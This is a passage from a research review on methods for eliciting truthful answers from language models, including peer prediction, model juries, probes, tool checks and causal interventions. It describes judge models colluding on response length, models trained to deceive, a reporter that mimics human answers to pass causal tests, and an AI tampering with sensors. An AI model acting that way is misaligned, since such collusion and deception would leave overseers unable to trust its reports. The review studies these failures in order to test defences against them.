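The result of training therefore depends on where it starts. Suppose each judge follows length on a random share m of the items and correctness on the rest. Following length more often raises a judge's reward when 0.50m is greater than 0.18(1 − m), which is when m exceeds about 26%. Below that share, the rewards push both judges towards correctness. Training that starts with judges that mostly follow correctness could improve them, even though another equilibrium gives higher rewards.

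### What the truthfulness theorems assume

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to language models. One model answers questions, and several others judge whether each answer is correct. For each pair of judges, the method splits the questions into two groups and makes a two-by-two table for each group, counting how often the judges gave each combination of reports. The reward is the product of the two tables' determinants. A determinant is zero when one judge's report gives no information about the other's, and it grows as the reports become more closely related.

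Their first theoretical result is that honest reporting earns a judge the highest expected payment whatever the other judges do, provided there are at least two judges and four questions. The example, with eight questions in two groups of four, contradicts this because if one judge follows length, the other has a higher expected payment by following it too. The expected payment is about 1.2 for the two honest judges and 9 for the two who follow length.

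The result fails here because it assumes that the judges' reports are independent once the correct answer is known. The honest pair meets this assumption because their errors are unrelated. For the other pair, an answer known to be correct can still be long or short, and one judge's report completely determines the other's.

The proof also assumes that every dishonest report is a distorted version of the judge's own opinion about correctness. Distorting an opinion can only weaken its relationship with other reports, so honest reports score highest. But a report based on length uses a different signal, and it can be more closely related to the other judge's report than any honest opinion is.

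Chen and colleagues justify the independence assumption by noting that the judges are separate models that process each answer separately. The judges therefore can't communicate, but they still read the same text and may have learned the same biases. In the Colombian law experiment, different models usually chose the same wrong option, which suggests that the errors of separate models can be strongly correlated.

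*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a different reward that also works for long written answers. A small language model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the increase in log probability. If the expert's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92.

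They prove two theorems:

- If all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payment for anyone.
- If their starting beliefs differ within limits, honest reporting is still approximately an equilibrium, as long as there are enough participants and experts with beliefs drawn from the same population.

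Both theorems define honesty as reporting one's own answer, and deception as changing it. They do not cover a group of participants who all base their answers on some second signal. They also do not guarantee that the honest answer is true. If every participant sincerely believes that bats are blind, they will all honestly report that misconception to the expert.

### Coordinating on a cheap signal

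Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) identified this problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, well before anyone applied peer prediction to language models. A student grading essays can read them carefully, which takes effort, or glance at their length and formatting. Earlier theorems assumed that careful reading was the only source of information.

Gao and colleagues prove that for any payment rule that uses only the reports and does not rely on knowing how the judges' signals are distributed, there is a situation in which honest grading is not the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. The proof takes two signals that the rule can elicit and supposes that the better-paid one takes less effort to observe. The payments stay the same because the reports are statistically identical whatever they describe.

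The result is stronger if careful grading takes effort. If the careful signal and an easier one have the same pattern of agreement, they earn the same payment, but the careful one also requires the effort of reading, so every judge prefers the easier one. These theorems show that a bad situation exists for each payment rule, but not how common such situations are. Shnayder and colleagues add that honesty is safe when the intended signal earns more than any other signal the judges could use. In the two-judge example, length violates this condition.

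Language models trained to agree as judges could learn to score text by its length, because length is easy to compute and the same for every judge. This doesn't require the judges to be lazy or to represent a plan to collude.

Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random share of the reports against a trusted evaluation and paying a fixed amount for the rest. They prove that, for all the payment rules they examined, this requires no more checks than combining checks with peer prediction. For the two judges, suppose careful judging costs 0.03, and a checked report earns its agreement with the truth minus chance agreement, which is 0.30 for a careful judge and zero for one who follows length. If unchecked reports earn a fixed payment, careful judging covers its cost once 10% of reports are checked. If peer prediction sets the payment for unchecked reports, about 56% must be checked before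 the honest equilibrium pays as much as the length equilibrium, because the payments for agreement favor the length equilibrium.

### Peer prediction with language models

The experimental results were better than this theory might suggest. Chen and colleagues used three judges with about 7 billion parameters each and compared their majority vote before and after the judges adjusted to one another's reports. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, it was 70.7%, compared with 60.0%.

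The individual results are also consistent with the judges converging. On ARC-Challenge, their accuracies began at 83%, 57% and 60% and all ended between 85% and 87%. The similarity alone isn't evidence that they converged on the truth, because judges converging on any shared variable would come to resemble one another. But the increase in accuracy is evidence of this, and suggests that correctness was the strongest thing the judges had in common on these questions. The method also keeps each judge close to its starting behaviour, which the theory assumes to be truthful.

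Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction could repair a dishonest model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers directly worked less well.

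In those experiments, three of the four participants that supplied answers were honest. When the researchers varied this number using a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert generally still favoured honesty, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion.

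The method's success also varied with the subject. The researchers measured how closely average scores followed average accuracy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 0 no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

For general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because participants' starting beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics. Shared misconceptions could have the same effect, since a popular mistake helps an expert predict what other participants will say. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

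### A jury that never sees the response

Judges can coordinate on a response's length only if they can see it. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) avoids this by having a panel of models from different developers solve each problem independently, then selecting the candidate solution whose final answer matches the panel's most common one. The panel members never read the candidates, so a solution's length, tone and formatting cannot affect the verdict.

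Liu compared ways of selecting from the same 12 candidate solutions to each problem. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the jury was right on 56.7% of problems, the highest score possible with those candidates. A majority vote among the candidates was right on 36.7%. On MATH-500, the jury scored 96.6% and the best of four trained reward models 95.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the jury scored 35.9% and the best reward model 32.3%.

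The advantage comes from errors that differ between models. The average correlation between errors, where 1 means that two solvers fail on exactly the same problems, was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. Errors are far from independent even across families, but models that fail on the same mathematics problem often disagree because their wrong answers can differ.

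Liu also used the jury as a reward, sampling several solutions from a model and using the jury's answers to choose which ones to train it on. This gave models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters most of the improvement they got from gold labels. In mathematics, then, agreement between different models can be a good substitute for an answer key.

It is a worse substitute where models share a mistake. On MATH-500, the four panel members agreed unanimously on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, their unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. Liu's formula for the chance that all M members give the same wrong answer, in its simplest form, is

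P(all agree on a wrong answer) = sᴹ × P(all M are wrong)

where s is the probability that a model that errs will choose the most popular mistake. If four models are all wrong on 20% of problems, they agree on the same mistake on 8% of problems when s is 0.8 and on 0.03% when s is 0.2. Adding members lowers the figure quickly when s is small but barely changes it when s is close to 1.

Liu examined all six GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimously wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in a format the grading program did not recognise. The other four involved habits the models shared. In one, every model reported an energy per mole, the usual convention in chemistry, when the reference answer was per gram. In another, every model attributed an absorption line in space to the source textbooks most often associate with it, but the reference answer was a different source.

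## What further information could single out truth?

To single out truth, a researcher needs a test on which truth and its rivals score differently. Logical consistency does not distinguish truth from a coherent character's beliefs, and it often does not distinguish truth from the predicted human answer. Correct labels, computer checks, descriptions of the evaluator and experiments on a model's activations can each exclude some rivals, but each depends on an assumption that may fail.

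### How many labels does it take?

A researcher can test whether a candidate feature is truth or a rival by comparing its answers with the correct ones on m questions, picked at random from those with known answers. A rival that is wrong on a fraction d of such questions gets all m right with probability (1 − d)ᵐ. For d = 0.05 and m = 60, this is about 4.6%.

| Share of checkable questions the rival gets wrong | Chance that 60 labels fail to expose it | Labels needed to bring that chance below 5% |
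|---|---|---|
| 20% | Less than 1 in 600,000 | 14 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of rivals. With K rivals, each wrong on at least a fraction d of the questions, the chance that any of them survives m labels is at most K(1 − d)ᵐ. If d is 0.05, 170 labels keep this chance below 5% for 300 rivals, and 328 labels do so for a million. The number of truth-like features in a model therefore matters less than whether each rival makes mistakes that people can check.

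A researcher who has already found both truth and a rival needs even fewer labels. They can find questions on which the two disagree without any labels, and one correct label on such a question shows which one is truth. In practice, probes make some errors, so a few more labels would be necessary.

The last row of the table covers rivals that are wrong only on questions nobody can check. It also covers a human simulator, which answers as a human judge would, when that judge supplies the labels. The simulator then matches every label, including the wrong ones, so collecting more labels never exposes it.

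That person's wrong labels also count against truth, as in the diamond example. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on bloggers' gender, the annotators also labelled 48 examples for use in prompts. Only 53.8% of those labels were correct, so the true answers would have contradicted about 22 of them.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Training on easy questions, which people can label reliably, works only if what a probe or model learns from them is also right on hard questions. A probe or model that learns to predict the human answer will match the labels on easy questions but be wrong on the hard questions that people get wrong.

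In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that training on easy questions carries over only weakly. They used the results of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets. In their formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher.

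They split each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew. When the gap was large, it sometimes made a model worse.

The difficulty scores also had little to do with what people find difficult. For example, problems with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models in one mathematics dataset (a correlation of 0.49) but not in another (−0.08). Questions that people find easy may therefore include some that are hard for a model. But these experiments measured how well whole models learned to answer, which is a different task from finding a feature that a model already has.

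### Models with a known false belief

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes more directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by building models whose answers depart from the truth in a known way. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models.

The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 25 + 13 = 48. When asked whether a city is its region's capital, he says yes if it is the most populous city in the region.

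The main test trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful probe it had closed:

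share of gap recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best of the other probes scored 0.79.

| Probe | Training examples | Share of gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
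| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |
| PCA | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |

The best method recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested on all of Bob's. Easy labels were therefore quite useful in these models, even when the output was untruthful.

CCS and PCA need labels only to decide which side is "true", so they can be trained on every question, including the hard ones. Doing so made both much worse, probably because Bob's prompts introduced a competing feature, the answer that the character in the prompt would give.

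The labels did not fully determine what the supervised probes learned either. In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that follows the model's output fits the labels as well as one that follows the truth. In Bob's prompts, probes on middle layers usually still followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output.

Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieved 95% of its best improvement over guessing on the kind of question it was trained on. This rule worked well on average, but it is an inductive bias and may not favour truth in other models.

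The experiment also made truth easier to find, because fine-tuning taught each model the correct answers in Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which a model never tracks the truth but gives wrong answers only to questions people cannot check. For example, a model might predict the human answer in every context, which would leave no truthful "Alice" prompts on which to train a probe.

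Trusted examples can also help detect when to distrust an answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new examples departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. Such a detector doesn't identify the right answer, and it too would miss a model that always predicts the human answer.

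More recent role-play experiments also suggest that probes trained on labelled statements mostly don't track a character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained such probes and had models play 15 historical characters. They scaled the probes' scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to answer as a character raised scores by only 0.05 for falsehoods the character would have believed, although the model almost always claimed the character's identity when asked.

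The character still had some effect. For all 15 characters, prompting or fine-tuning a model to play the character lowered the scores of falsehoods, but less for those the character would have believed than for similar ones the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. That is a plausible alternative to truth here, because many old books say that light travels through an aether.

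### Checks outside the model

Running a program or checking a proof can expose a popular mistake even when nobody knows the answer in advance. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues use such checks to improve majority-vote rewards. For each sampled solution, a second language model writes a short Python program that repeats the calculation. If the program's result matches the solution's final answer, that solution counts as several votes.

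Suppose four of ten samples give the wrong answer 12, three give the right answer 15, and a solution that passes a check counts as five votes instead of one. If the check passes two of the solutions that give 15 and no others, 15 wins by 11 votes to 4. If it passes one solution of each kind, 12 wins by 8 votes to 7. The check therefore has to favour correct solutions, but it can make some mistakes.

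The checker in the main experiment was right only about 73% of the time, which is why giving verified solutions extra votes worked better than discarding the others. With a very weak checker, the labels became less stable than those from ordinary majority voting.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with verified votes gave 20.8% accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 15.8% for ordinary majority votes. The difference is only one and a half problems out of 30, but verified voting also did better in the other 14 comparisons across five models and three benchmarks. Half of the gain on AIME came from having the second model check solutions without running code, so outside evidence was not the only cause.

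The effect was larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, A claims that B is a knave, and B claims that they are different types. If A were a knight, B would be a knave who had told the truth, which is impossible, so A is the knave and B the knight. A program called a solver can check this once a model has translated the puzzle into logical formulas. Training with ordinary majority votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver's checks raised it to 78.5%.

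These methods assume that the program or formula represents the original question correctly. If the solution and the checking program both treat "at least three" as "exactly three", their results will match and the error will go undetected. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

Many questions have no such check. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a diamond is still in a vault, and an AI system might tamper with the evidence from a camera or other sensor. The Alignment Research Center considered proposals to add or strengthen sensors but was mainly interested in cases where people cannot prevent tampering.

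### Describing the quality of the evaluator

Developers may know that their feedback is flawed without being able to correct it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) include a description of the evaluator in each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training data and hope that the model's answers improve accordingly.

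They tested this with one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to judge whether it was correct. The prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility, s. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing this out and s for agreeing. The prompts used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and 0 in the final test.

| Training | Wrong agreement with the user | Accuracy |
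|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The shuffled descriptions show that extra text in the prompt was not enough. However, the result was unreliable. Training succeeded with six of nine random seeds, and with the other three the model kept agreeing with users as it had before training.

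The reward also makes this test easier than the problem that motivates it. When s is below 1, a model receives more reward for correcting the user than for agreeing. The training data therefore contained many cases in which honesty received more reward, and the final test extended that pattern. An evaluator who cannot detect a mistake provides no such cases for that mistake.

A second experiment lacked this advantage. Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop.

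The method assumes that a model will extend the pattern from flawed evaluators to an ideal one in the intended way. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar proposal, in which each label carries a number for how careful the evaluator was. It warned that the model might learn to predict what evaluators of each level would say. A number higher than any real evaluator's could then produce bad answers, because the training data doesn't show which answers should go with it. The method still doesn't rule out a model that predicts what a very careful human would conclude instead of what is true.

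### Changing a feature and observing the output

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses this information. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such an intervention as stronger evidence than an accurate probe. It also notes that a feature may predict which of two conflicting sources a model will follow, but changing that feature may not make the model choose the reliable one.

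Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the prompts instructed the model to answer incorrectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked these features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

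They then removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed:

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The probe's direction therefore affected the answers, but the features most closely aligned with it were not the most influential. Removing features did not make the model more truthful. In one test, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come mainly from one layer of one model.

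Other experiments also found that a direction useful for detecting truth can be poor at producing it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which a model's activations contained a true answer but the model did not give it. Removing the probe's direction restored the true answer on none of them, while removing the direction for the false answer restored it on 11. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), directions specific to one subject changed behaviour much more than general ones, but even the specific directions had little effect on questions where the model already preferred the wrong answer.

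Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model's output, so these tests need controls. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares an intervention's effect on the probability of correct words with its effect on the probability of random words.

Even a clear effect on the output does not show that a feature represents truth. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Replacing the activations along a small set of directions with those from another text changed which colour a model gave as Anna's belief. But the same directions controlled the answer about the real cup, with 87–95% of their full effect in the three main models.

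A separate set of directions at the end of the question distinguished belief from reality. Changing these directions switched the answer between the colour Anna believed and the real one in every test case. A useful causal test therefore includes questions about both a character's belief and reality, and checks that changing the feature affects only the intended answer.

This test could rule out a feature that follows Anna's beliefs, but "reality" in the experiment is only what the text presents as real. If the narrator were mistaken about the cup, the feature for reality would presumably follow the narrator's account.

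Causal tests can even favour the wrong feature. Suppose a model has been trained on human ratings to give whatever answer a judge would accept. The predicted human answer would then control the output, while the model's own information about truth might have little effect on it. A researcher who chose the more influential feature would therefore choose the human simulator.

A further problem is that a trained reporter could learn to pass causal tests. The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that normally answers as a human would but also monitors one part of the predictor's activations. If a researcher alters that part, the reporter treats the change as a hypothetical and predicts what a human would say about it. Its answers would then change plausibly without tracking what the predictor represents as true.

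### Tests for a new method

Farquhar and colleagues recommended testing new methods with altered prompts and scoring them against features other than truth. Together with later experiments, their work suggests the following tests for any method that claims to find truth without labels:

1. Add a competing opinion to the prompts, and make it independent of the right answer. Try an opinion that the prompt only implies as well as a stated one, because a probe might detect matching words instead of a belief.

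2. Measure agreement with the rival as well as with truth, especially on questions where the two differ. Suppose an expert is right on 180 of 200 questions. A probe that follows the expert and a truth probe with a 10% error rate both score 90%. On the 20 questions the expert gets wrong, the first scores 0 and the second about 18.

3. Use many random seeds and report every result. If a method fails on a third of seeds, three runs will all succeed about 30% of the time, and the failure will go unnoticed.

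4. Vary the wording of the prompts. When Mallen and colleagues replaced a single template with a mixture of styles for Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%. The best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%.

5. Compare the method with one that ignores consistency, such as PCA. If both do equally well, the result is no evidence that consistency helped. Random probes show how well a method can do without learning anything, and a probe trained on gold labels shows whether the activations contain the answer at all.

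6. Change the proportion of true and false examples. For detecting malicious computer commands, Canavan and colleagues used training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, since real threats are rare.

7. Include questions that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, on which a good method should give scores between "true" and "false". None of the methods they tested handled this reliably.

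8. Count every label used along the way. Researchers often use labels to choose the layer, or to decide which side of a probe means "true", even when the training itself uses none.

9. Compare falsehoods that many people believe with falsehoods on the same subject that hardly anyone believes. A probe that follows truth should score both equally low, while one that follows the predicted human answer should score the popular falsehoods higher.
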